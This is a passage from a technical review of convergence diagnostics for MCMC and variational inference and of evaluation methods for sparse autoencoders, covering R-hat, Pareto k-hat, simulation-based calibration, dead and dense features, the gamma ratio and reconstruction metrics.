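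Undetected error also limits how much accuracy a reported ESS can guarantee. If a checklist can miss a bias of size $d$ in the estimate of a quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$, passing it guarantees no more accuracy than $\sigma^2/d^2$ independent draws would give. If the checklist can miss a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation, that limit is 100 draws, even if the software reports an ESS of 5,000.

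Matsui Smola then built a stopping rule with a guarantee, but it requires many chains. On five regression problems with real data, it would have needed more than 2,300 chains to bring the allowance for using a limited number of chains below the chosen tolerance. Without allowances for uncertainty, the rule stopped 637 times, and in 198 of those the remaining error was clearly above the tolerance.

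### How hard convergence is to test

A diagnostic could use information other than averages, such as the sampler's code. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, therefore studied how hard it is for any algorithm to estimate convergence time.

The task is simplified in several ways. The algorithm receives the complete rule for generating the chain's next state, a time $t$, and a correct upper limit on how long the chain takes to converge. It only has to distinguish a chain that is already close to its target at time $t$ from one that is still far away at a later time $ct$. For anything in between, either answer is acceptable. "Close" could mean that no event's probability differs from its target value by more than 1/8, and "far" that some event's probability differs by at least 1/2.

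The task is still hard if the upper limit is sufficiently longer than $t$. When the algorithm is also given the starting point, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class SZK (statistical zero knowledge). Computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all of these in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. If the chain has to converge from every starting point, the problem is coNP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no solution. Without an upper limit on the convergence time, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

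These results make it very unlikely that anyone will find a fast test that works for every chain. Because they concern the worst case, they do not rule out a fast, reliable test for a particular family of models, such as linear regressions.

### Alarms when nothing is wrong

R-hat can also raise false alarms, because it is high whenever chains settle in different places, even if those places represent the same answer. *The MCMC convergence graph* gives the example of a model of how the painkiller remifentanil moves through the body. In the model, a central compartment exchanges the drug with two outer ones, and the data contain only the drug's concentration in the central compartment. Swapping the exchange rates of the two outer compartments, which statisticians call *label switching*, therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

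The researchers ran eight chains to fit the model to data from 65 people. Three chains settled on one labelling and five on the other. R-hat was between 8 and 18 for the four exchange rates, but about 1.002 for the rate at which the body eliminates the drug, so someone interested only in elimination could have used the results as they were.

The paper proposes recognising such cases by calculating R-hat for every pair of chains and drawing a graph. A line joins two chains if their R-hat is below a limit, by default 1.05. If all the chains mix well, they form one connected group. Chains that have settled at different peaks form several groups, and a chain that is not joined to any other forms a group of its own. For the drug model, the graph had one group of three chains and one of five, and no pair within a group had an R-hat above 1.007.

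Separate groups of chains can also represent different answers. In another example, the researchers fitted a single line to data that came half from a line with slope 1 and half from a line with slope −1. R-hat for the slope was 45, and the two groups of chains gave slopes of −0.95 and 0.96. These slopes make opposite predictions, so the disagreement contained information about the data. The graph has two groups in both examples, so users have to look at the estimates to tell the examples apart.

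The number of chains in a group depends on where the chains started and how they moved, so it does not measure how probable the region they occupy is. Finding all the peaks can also take many chains. If there are ten peaks and each of 20 chains is equally likely to land on any of them, on average 2.7 chains will be alone at their peaks, and they will look the same in the graph as chains that have failed. A peak that no chain visits does not appear in the graph, so the four trapped chains in Matsui Smola's experiment would form a single connected group.

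A neural network can compute the same function with a huge number of different weight settings. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. If the neurons use the tanh activation function, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron also leaves the function unchanged. One layer of 16 such neurons therefore has $16! \times 2^{16}$, or about $10^{18}$, equivalent settings. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer et al., 2024) cites a figure of more than $10^{200}$ for networks that are still small.

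Sommer and colleagues used MCMC to sample the weights of small networks and concluded that the usual R-hat is not useful for this purpose. In the first layer, the chains stayed at separate peaks and differed strongly, even in networks that predicted well. In deeper layers, the weights varied widely within each chain, which lowered R-hat. Averaging R-hat over all the weights could then wrongly suggest that the whole network had converged.

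Researchers can instead calculate R-hat on the network's predictions for held-out data, which are the same for all equivalent settings of the weights. This removes the false alarms caused by symmetry, but Sommer and colleagues found that the result depended on the quantity they monitored. R-hat was fairly close to 1.1 for the size of the prediction error, but often considerably higher for the log-likelihood, which also reflects how confident the predictions are. The chains had found different functions, and combining them improved the predictions. On aerofoil noise data, the combined draws had an average error of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for a single network trained in the ordinary way, although this comparison left out chains that did worse than a linear model.

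For this reason, Sommer and colleagues prefer to check each chain separately, splitting it into four parts and tracking its predictive score as draws accumulate. This avoids penalising useful variety among chains. But a stuck chain can look stable on its own, as each of Gelman and Rubin's two Ising runs did, so users still need to compare scores across chains.

SAEs have the same kind of symmetry as neural networks. Reordering an SAE's features doesn't change its reconstructions, so feature 17 in one run need not resemble feature 17 in another, and users have to match features before comparing them. People who only want a neural network's predictions can ignore its weights and compare functions, but people who use an SAE to interpret a model report the features themselves. Two dictionaries that reconstruct activations equally well but contain different features are therefore not equivalent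 for interpretation.

### Checks for answers found by optimisation

Training an SAE involves optimisation rather than sampling, so its closest Bayesian counterpart is *variational inference*. This method approximates the posterior $p$ by searching a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions, for the member $q$ closest to $p$. Like SAE training, the search always returns an answer, so users need to know whether it has converged and whether $q$ approximates $p$ well.

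*Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) points out that R-hat can help determine whether the search has settled. Each step of the search uses a noisy estimate of the best direction, so the search keeps jittering around the optimum. In *Robust, Accurate Stochastic Optimization for Variational Inference*, Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2020) treat the search's successive positions as draws from a chain. They use split R-hat, which they can compute even for a single run, to judge when the jitter has become stable. From then on they average the positions, and they stop once the effective sample size is large enough and the Monte Carlo standard error is small enough.

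In tests on linear regressions, the family contained the exact posterior, so all the error came from the search. The standard rule, which stops when the objective changes by less than a set amount, stopped too early. Averaging the positions and using the new stopping rule both improved accuracy, especially in high-dimensional problems.

A single finished SAE dictionary has no within-run variation, but the later steps of training could supply something similar. This variation would reflect the optimiser's jitter, which depends on settings such as the step size. It would not show how much the dictionary would change with different text or a different seed. Training that looks stable may also have settled on a poor dictionary.

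To judge the answer itself, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, proposed a statistic called *Pareto k-hat*. The objective that the search maximises is no use for this, because its scale has no natural zero point and no particular value means "good enough". Calculating k-hat takes three steps:

1. Draw many values $\theta_s$ from the approximation $q$.
2. For each, compute the ratio $r_s = p(\theta_s, y)/q(\theta_s)$, where $y$ is the data. The numerator is the posterior density times an unknown constant.
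3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest ratios. Its shape parameter is k-hat, written $\hat k$.

A very large ratio means that $q$ gives too little probability to a region with high posterior probability. The larger $\hat k$ is, the more a few very large ratios dominate, and above 0.5 the variance of the ratios is infinite. Yao and colleagues regard values below 0.5 as good and those up to 0.7 as usable. Above 0.7, they advise improving the approximation or switching to MCMC.

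$\hat k$ revealed several failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In a regression with 100 predictors, $\hat k$ was 0.61 when the search ran to a strict tolerance but 4.4 when it stopped at the default one. For a model of leukaemia with 7,129 genetic measurements on 72 patients, variational inference took minutes where MCMC took hours, but $\hat k$ was 9.8. In a set of logistic regressions, the approximation to the posterior became worse as the correlation between predictors increased, and $\hat k$ rose with the error, but predictions on new data improved, so a user relying on predictive accuracy would have been misled.

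However, $\hat k$ can also miss an entire peak. Yao and colleagues describe a posterior with 80% of its probability in a peak at 0 and 20% in a distant peak at 3. A search among normal distributions will settle on one peak, and every draw from $q$ then comes from that peak. The ratio of the posterior density to $q$ is the same for all these draws, 0.8 if the search found the larger peak and 0.2 if it found the smaller. Because none of the ratios are extreme, $\hat k$ is 0, a perfect score, even if the approximation has missed 80% of the posterior. Users can't detect the problem from the size of the ratio either, because they know the posterior only up to an unknown constant and can't tell a ratio of 0.2 from a ratio of 1.

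The cause is the same as in the experiment with four trapped chains, since $\hat k$ uses only draws from the approximation under test. Yao and colleagues suggest starting the search from several widely spread points. They also note that missing a peak in a model with many unknowns usually distorts the approximation enough to raise $\hat k$, as happened in the leukaemia model. SAE users cannot use $\hat k$ directly because it requires the target density at any chosen point, and nothing comparable is available for a model's true features.

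### Testing on simulated data

*Simulation-based calibration* checks software against answers that the user knows in advance. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Draw a "true" value $\tilde\theta$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset $y$ from the model, using that value.
3. Run the software on $y$ to obtain $M$ posterior draws.
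4. Count how many of the draws are below $\tilde\theta$. This count is the rank of the true value.
5. Repeat many times and examine the distribution of the ranks.

Given the simulated data, the true value and correct posterior draws have the same distribution, so every rank of the true value among the $M$ draws, from 0 to $M$, should be equally common. If the software's intervals are too narrow, the true value falls outside the draws too often, and ranks near 0 and $M$ are too common. If the estimates are too high, low ranks are too common.

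This version of the test can't detect a faulty program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so all the ranks are equally common and the program passes. Modrák and colleagues showed that this gap, which many researchers had thought unavoidable, comes from ranking only the parameters. They recommend also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, in particular the likelihood, the probability of $y$ given $\theta$. Since $\tilde\theta$ generated the data, its likelihood is usually higher than that of random draws from the prior, so the ranks cluster near $M$ and expose the fault. They proved that quantities of this kind can in principle reveal any mismatch between the simulator and the software, though the user still has to choose the right one.

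Calibration tests can find problems that $\hat k$ does not. When Yao and colleagues applied variational inference to the eight-schools model, rewriting the model reduced $\hat k$ from 1.00 to 0.64, within the usable range. Their version of the calibration test showed that the fit overestimated the spread between schools before the change and underestimated it afterwards. The test can also detect a missing peak, because the simulated true values come from the whole prior and will sometimes fall in a region the approximation does not cover.

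The test measures average performance over simulated datasets, so a method can pass it and still do badly on the real data. In the leukaemia model, the test found no bias in one coefficient that variational inference had strongly underestimated for the real patients. A failed test also does not show whether the fault lies in the simulator, the model code or the algorithm.

Simulated data also cannot show whether the model's assumptions fit the real data. This limit applies to tests of SAEs on synthetic activations built from known directions, such as those by Korznikov and colleagues. Poor recovery of the known directions is strong evidence against a method, because the synthetic data satisfy the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions. Good recovery is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a real language model's activations may not satisfy that assumption.

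## How can dead features be found, and can they be predicted before training?

Counting dead features is the easiest check to run on a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It requires only a record of which features were active on a sample of text, without known answers or a second training run.

### Why a dead feature stays dead

Training adjusts a feature only on tokens where the feature is active. For one token, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the decoder direction $d_j$ is

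$$\frac{\partial \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\partial d_j} = -2\,z_j\,(x-\hat x)$$

which is zero whenever the strength $z_j$ is zero. The encoder weights get no gradient either, because the sparsity rule returns zero for a whole range of scores, so a small change in the weights makes no difference to the output. A feature that is silent on every token therefore stays as it is. It can revive only if something else changes, such as a bias that all the features share or the scores of the features it competes with.

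Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that if 70% of the features in a dictionary of 32,000 are dead, it can represent at most 9,600 concepts. With fewer live features, one feature may again respond to several unrelated things, which is the problem the SAE was meant to solve. Large dictionaries are especially prone to dead features. Gao and colleagues cite one with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive.

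### How much text a dead count needs

Whether a feature counts as dead depends on how many tokens someone checked. Suppose a feature is active on a share $f$ of all tokens. If the tokens were independent, the probability of seeing no activity in $N$ of them would be

$$(1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN}$$

A feature active on one token in a million would look dead 90% of the time after 100,000 tokens, 37% of the time after a million, and almost never after ten million. In real text, it would look dead more often than this, because rare topics tend to be concentrated in a few documents.

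The windows researchers use to decide whether a feature is dead differ by a factor of about a thousand. Simon and colleagues count a feature as dead if it is silent on 100,000 held-out examples. They justify this window by showing that death rates level off by about that point in the models they tested. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked back over about 100 million activations in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early SAE paper from Anthropic. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on synthetic data, found that some features counted as dead over a window of a million samples still activated occasionally. The paper takes this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

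Some rare features are useful, however. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often a feature was active and how interpretable it was. One of the most interpretable features, for a raised half of the diaphragm, was active on 159 of 500,000 samples. In a check of 10,000 samples, that feature would have about a 4% chance of looking dead.

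### Density histograms and the ultra-rare cluster

The *density* of a feature, the share of tokens on which it is active, gives more detail than a dead count, which only sorts features into dead and live. Bricken and colleagues plotted the densities of all the features in a dictionary as a histogram on a logarithmic scale. In one dictionary, trained on a one-layer language model, the histogram had peaks near $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$. They informally inspected the features and found that almost all in the higher-density group were interpretable and almost none in the lower-density group were.

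A dead count misses the lower group, which Bricken and colleagues called the ultralow density cluster, because its features are still occasionally active. In Neel Nanda's replication, which accompanies the paper, the dead count was zero, but more than half of the dictionary's features had densities below $10^{-4}$. Nearly all of these rare features had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them were active on one input.

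These two dictionaries also show why a fixed limit on density is risky. The limit of $10^{-4}$ that suited Nanda's dictionary would have rejected the interpretable features near $10^{-5}$ in the other dictionary. It is safer to look for a gap in density between two groups of features. When the groups overlapped, as they often did in wide dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty, Bricken and colleagues could still separate them by also using each feature's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions.

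In February 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, proposed that ultra-rare features were ones the sparsity penalty was killing before they found a useful direction. Whenever such a feature was active, training pushed its weights towards zero. The weights that survived were on neurons whose input to the encoder was nearly constant, where they acted as a negative bias and made the feature even rarer. Consistent with this explanation, longer training turned more of the ultra-rare features into dead ones.

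### Attempts to revive dead features

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by *resampling* them at four points during training. Each feature that had been silent for 12,500 steps got a fresh start:

1. Measure the SAE's loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs and pick one, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
2. Point the feature's decoder direction at that input.
3. Point the encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average size for live features, and set the feature's encoder bias to zero. The feature then responds weakly, and only to similar inputs.
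4. Reset the optimiser's records for the changed weights.

This produced more features in the interpretable group and a lower total loss. But it also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

*Ghost gradients*, which Anthropic introduced in January 2024, give dead features a gradient on every step instead. The method runs the SAE a second time with only the dead features, replacing ReLU with an exponential function, which has a positive slope even for negative scores. It scales the output to half the size of the reconstruction error and adds a penalty for the difference between the two. This pushes dead features towards reconstructing what the live ones miss. The resulting dictionaries had few dead features and often none, but training took roughly twice as much compute.

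The benefit soon disappeared. In February the team reported that a bug had applied ghost gradients to every feature at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the loss worse. In March, Anthropic no longer saw a meaningful improvement from ghost gradients, because other changes to training had superseded them. In April, Anthropic reported that with a new training recipe, fewer than 1% of features were dead without either remedy. The recipe starts each feature's encoder and decoder in the same direction and changes the sparsity penalty.

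Gao and colleagues' *AuxK* loss is a cheaper relative of ghost gradients. Let $e = x - \hat x$ be the reconstruction error, and let $\hat e$ be an attempt to reconstruct it from the dead features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32, and it adds about 10% to the cost. AuxK can be very effective. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, it cut the average number of dead features from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. With a similar loss, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) recorded at most 3 dead features out of 16,384.

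Later training methods focus more on preventing dead features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses a small penalty to give inactive features a gradient from the start, and sets the initial biases so that every feature activates at a chosen rate.

### Why some features are dead before training starts

All of these remedies address problems that arise during training. Simon and colleagues found a different cause of dead features when they trained the same kind of SAE on many models. Almost no features were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. AuxK helped on some models but left at least 75% of features dead in the worst cases.

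In the layers with high death rates, a few dimensions of the activation had large values that hardly changed from one input to the next. At the start of training the biases are zero, so a feature with encoder weights $w_j$ has the score $w_j \cdot x$. If $\mu$ is the mean activation, this score splits into two parts:

$$w_j \cdot x = \underbrace{w_j\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_j\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

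The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal depends on content. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with standard deviation 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension starts with a shift of +10 and is active on every input. A feature with a weight of −0.01 starts with a shift of −10 and is never active.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem with the ratio

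$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. The expected death rate follows in four steps:

1. The initial encoder weights are random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Across features, the shift is therefore approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$.
2. By the same argument, the signal is approximately normal with standard deviation $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$.
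3. Among $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ standard deviations above zero, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A feature dies if its shift is too negative for even that signal to lift its score above zero.
4. The share of features with such a shift is

$$P(\text{score never above zero}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

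The number of dimensions cancels, so $\gamma$ has the same meaning for models of different widths.

TopK SAEs are more demanding, because a feature must also rank among the $k$ highest scores out of $n$. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts decide the ranking and nearly the same $k$ features win on every input. The bar is then the shift that only $k$ features exceed, which is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above the average:

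$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $k = 64$, $n = 8{,}192$ and $N = 100{,}000$, $t_k$ is 2.42 and $C$ is 4.26. At $\gamma = 5$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.85, so the two rates are $\Phi(-0.85) \approx 20\%$ and $\Phi(1.57) \approx 94\%$.

| $\gamma$ | Score never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

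The last column includes the features in the middle column, since a feature that never scores above zero also never ranks. At $\gamma = 15$, only about 130 of the 8,192 features are alive when training begins. The rates also depend on how many inputs the user checks. At $\gamma = 5$, the 20% in the middle column would be 27% with 1,000 inputs and 17% with a million.

Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with the initial death rate in 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genome models. Without fitting anything to the data, they found a Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the cases in the same order, of 0.82 for features that never score above zero and 0.89 for features that score above zero but never reach the top $k$.

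Tokens with unusually large activations inflate $\sigma$ and hide the problem, so Simon and colleagues rescale each token's activation to a standard size before measuring $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, which would have pointed users to the wrong layers. The formula can also overestimate how many features are dead when the signals have heavy tails. In one layer of ESM3, the largest signal was about eight standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, large enough to activate many features that the formula counts as dead.

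$\gamma$ can be computed before training with a single pass over a batch of activations. It points to a specific cause of dead features and a remedy, much as the divergent transitions did in the eight-schools model. A count of dead features, like a high R-hat, does not identify the cause.

### Which features recover during training

$\gamma$ predicts how many features are dead at initialisation, but some of them revive during training. In one layer of GPT-2, a third of the features were dead at initialisation, yet Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried.

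Features that score above zero but never reach the top $k$ revive fairly quickly. In synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, most did so within 200,000 steps, because the winning features' scores fell and freed places in the top $k$. Features whose scores are always negative can revive only once the shared bias, which the SAE subtracts from the activation before encoding, has learned the mean. With $\gamma$ at 5 or less, the bias had covered 99% of the distance to the mean after about 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of the features were still dead.

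This also explains why AuxK works on some models and not others. AuxK applies ReLU to the dead features' scores, so it gives no gradient to features with negative scores. It helps mainly by keeping borderline features from falling below zero while the winners shrink, which matters at moderate $\gamma$. At high $\gamma$, most dead features were below zero from the start. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) therefore replaces the ReLU in the auxiliary loss with a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative scores. In a synthetic check, this change gave a gradient to features that had received none under ReLU, but the check did not test whether those features became useful.

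Two layers with the same $\gamma$ can have very different shares of dead features after training. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of their features were dead at the start. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3. AlphaFold3's mean activation was 160 times as large, so its bias had to move much further.

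### Mean-centring and the death it leaves

If a constant offset kills the features, subtracting it should keep them alive. Simon and colleagues subtracted it by setting the SAE's shared bias to the centre of the activations before training, which adds no computation when the SAE runs. Without any auxiliary loss, the share of features dead at initialisation fell from 83% to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. By the end of training on ESM3, about 75% of features were dead with no remedy, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with mean-centring.

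Mean-centring also produced better features. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one feature could reliably identify. An ordinary dictionary of 8,192 features captured 73, and a mean-centred one of the same size captured 127. A mean-centred dictionary with a quarter as many features still captured 100.

The choice of centre affects how many features are dead at the start. In some models, a few tokens with extreme activations pull the mean away from where most activations lie. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of features were dead at the start without centring, and 89% were dead after subtracting the mean. None were dead after subtracting the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations.

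Even with centring, 73% of features for Evo1, a model of DNA, were still dead at initialisation, and about 58% were dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal components, the independent directions of variation, accounted for 99% of the variance, and features that happened to line up with those directions always activated ahead of the others. Rescaling all the components to equal variance removed the problem, but it also made the SAE weight tiny variations as heavily as large ones. A user can predict this kind of feature death too, from the *effective rank*, which measures how many components share the variance. In the affected layers, it was below about 2% of the number of dimensions.

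Neither measurement covers features that die because of training. A mean-centred SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 started with no features dead because of the offset, but with a strong enough sparsity penalty, about 80% were dead by the end of training.

### Features that are active too often

SAEs are supposed to be sparse, but many also have features at the right-hand end of the density histogram, active on 10–50% of tokens. Sometimes these features signal a problem. In 2024 Anthropic tried a sparsity penalty that penalised strong activations less, and the SAEs reconstructed activations better for a given L0. But their features were much harder to interpret, which the team traced to a large number of high-density features that it could not get rid of.

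Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens, are a by-product of training. They took an SAE trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions its dense features covered from the layer's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the dense features reappeared.

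The density therefore comes from the model's activations. The model may still not use these directions, since a constant offset is also part of the activations. According to Simon and colleagues, features aligned with a large mean start out active on every input, so some dense features could be the counterparts of dead ones.

Stronger evidence comes from features with an identifiable role. Sun and colleagues found dense features that track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others that promote words with a particular first letter. One feature was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Another group had little direct effect on which token the model predicted, but removing some of these features changed the uncertainty of the predictions far more than removing random features did. Many dense features also formed pairs with nearly opposite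 directions. A feature's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions, and at least one of them may be active most of the time.

A density alarm can therefore be false. A user who deletes every feature with a density above 10% may remove information that the model needs on every token, such as the token's position in the text.

### What a low dead count leaves open

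A feature counts as live if it is sometimes active, but it can still be wrong. An SAE can also reach a low dead count by giving up sparsity or concept coverage. On Evo1 and AlphaFold3, mean-centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead features, but their L0 was above 640 when the target was 64. On ESM3, rescaling every activation to a standard size cut dead features to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than the one trained without rescaling, which had 75% dead features.

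Revival losses make the dead-feature count harder to interpret, because they train the SAE to lower it. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard SAE with one that scores features by their angle to the activation, ignoring its size. With an auxiliary loss to revive dead features, both had almost none and reconstructed activations about equally well, but the angle-based SAE did 14.6% better at sparse probing, which tests how well a few features predict a chosen property. The auxiliary loss had also hidden a difference in dead features. Without it, 61–83% of the standard SAE's features were dead across three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B, compared with 28–72% of the angle-based SAE's.

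*Explanations that Transfer* reports a drop from 2,713 dead features to 38, but the benefit is similarly hard to judge because the paper leaves the effect on search quality to future work. On synthetic data, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports recovery of rare true features alongside the dead count. On a real model, users have to judge the live features by other means, and many start with how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

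## Does good reconstruction mean that the right features were found?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs activations badly has lost information, so its features give an incomplete account of the model. Good reconstruction is much weaker evidence that the SAE found the right features, because dictionaries with the wrong features can also reconstruct activations well, sometimes better than dictionaries with the right ones.

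### Four measures of reconstruction

Training directly lowers the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, but this error depends on the scale of the activations, so it is hard to compare between layers or models. Explained variance corrects for scale, but neither measure reflects how the model uses the activation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that a feature's effect on the squared error may have little to do with its importance for the model's predictions. An SAE can therefore use much of its capacity on details that hardly affect those predictions.

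Researchers measure the effect on the model by running it on the same text twice, once normally and once with the reconstruction $\hat x$ in place of $x$ at one layer. They compare the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.139 on the text Braun and colleagues used, and the reconstruction from one of their ordinary SAEs raised it by 0.145.

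Many papers rescale this rise into a score called *loss recovered*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Replacing the whole activation with zeros erases everything the earlier layers computed, so almost any SAE does far better. Suppose it leaves GPT-2 small guessing uniformly among its 50,257 possible tokens, which gives a loss of about 10.8:

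| Rise in loss | Loss recovered | Probability of the correct token, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.77 | 90% | 46% |
| 1.54 | 80% | 21% |

The last column is a geometric average over tokens. An SAE that recovers 90% of the loss more than halves the average probability of the correct token.

The same rise in loss is also more serious in a better model, because the last small improvements take most of the training compute. Gao and colleagues therefore converted the rise in loss into an equivalent loss of compute. When they inserted their SAE of 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

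Loss recovered can exceed 1. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE that rewrites each token's activation at the layer that matters most for predicting the next token. The reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20, giving a score of 1.03. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the SAE removing parts of the activation that do not help the prediction. Their method also uses the correct next token to choose the layer, which may contribute. In either case, the SAE changed the model's behaviour, so a score above 1 does not mean the reconstruction is more faithful.

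The *KL divergence* compares the whole output distribution instead of only the probability of the correct token. If the original model gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the model with the SAE gives it $Q(v)$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Suppose the original model gives 20% to the correct token, 70% to token A and 10% to token B, and the SAE swaps the probabilities of A and B. The loss on this token is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 1.17. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers KL for this reason. One reader replied that some changes among the wrong tokens may be noise that needs no explanation.

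A low KL divergence does not show that the model is still computing its output in the usual way. Braun and colleagues trained "end-to-end" SAEs to minimise KL divergence instead of squared error. One raised the loss by 0.144, almost exactly as much as the ordinary SAE did, and used 27.5 active features per token, compared with the ordinary SAE's 69.4. However, it left the activations in later layers much further from their normal values than the ordinary SAE did, so the model may have reached similar outputs by a different route. Measuring the squared error in later layers can reveal this. When they added that error to the training loss, the later activations stayed about as close to normal as with the ordinary SAE, and the new SAE needed 36.8 active features per token.

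### Why errors of the same size do different damage

Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did, depending on the layer. SAEs can shrink activations, but shrinking the original activations by the same amount had almost no effect, so the damage came from the direction of the error. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, so errors building up across tokens cannot fully explain it. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

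One possible explanation is that random noise is an unusually harmless kind of error. For a small error $e$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top} F e$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, including those that hardly affect the output. If the output responds equally to 250 of 1,000 dimensions and not at all to the rest, an error confined to those 250 does four times as much damage as random noise of the same length.

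In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this with more realistic noise. They generated pairs of random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between the two as the direction of the error. They also tried differences between pairs of real activations. Both kinds of noise generally produced a KL divergence much closer to the SAE's, and nearly equal to it at layer 6. The match varied considerably between layers, and they tested only GPT-2 small, but the result suggests that much of the original gap came from the choice of noise.

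Another reply to Gurnee was that a high KL divergence might be a good sign. Suppose later layers read an activation along many feature directions and ignore small values as interference. In 768 dimensions, a random error of length 10 typically changes the reading along any one direction by about 0.4, which the model may filter out. An SAE with the right direction but an error of 10 in one feature's strength changes the reading along that direction by 10. This changes the output more than the random error does, even though the dictionary is correct.

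Gurnee answered that if this account were right, SAE errors would always do far more damage than random ones, and random errors would all have similar effects. But many SAE reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random error, others did much more, and the effects of random errors varied widely. The argument still shows that KL divergence alone cannot rank dictionaries, because it combines errors in the feature directions with errors in their strengths. Another reader noted that on synthetic data, SAEs can leave some reconstruction error even after finding nearly all the true directions.

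### What the error contains

If the error were noise unrelated to the activation, nobody could predict it from the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of it is predictable. They fitted a linear regression from activations to errors,

$$x - \hat x = Bx + c + r$$

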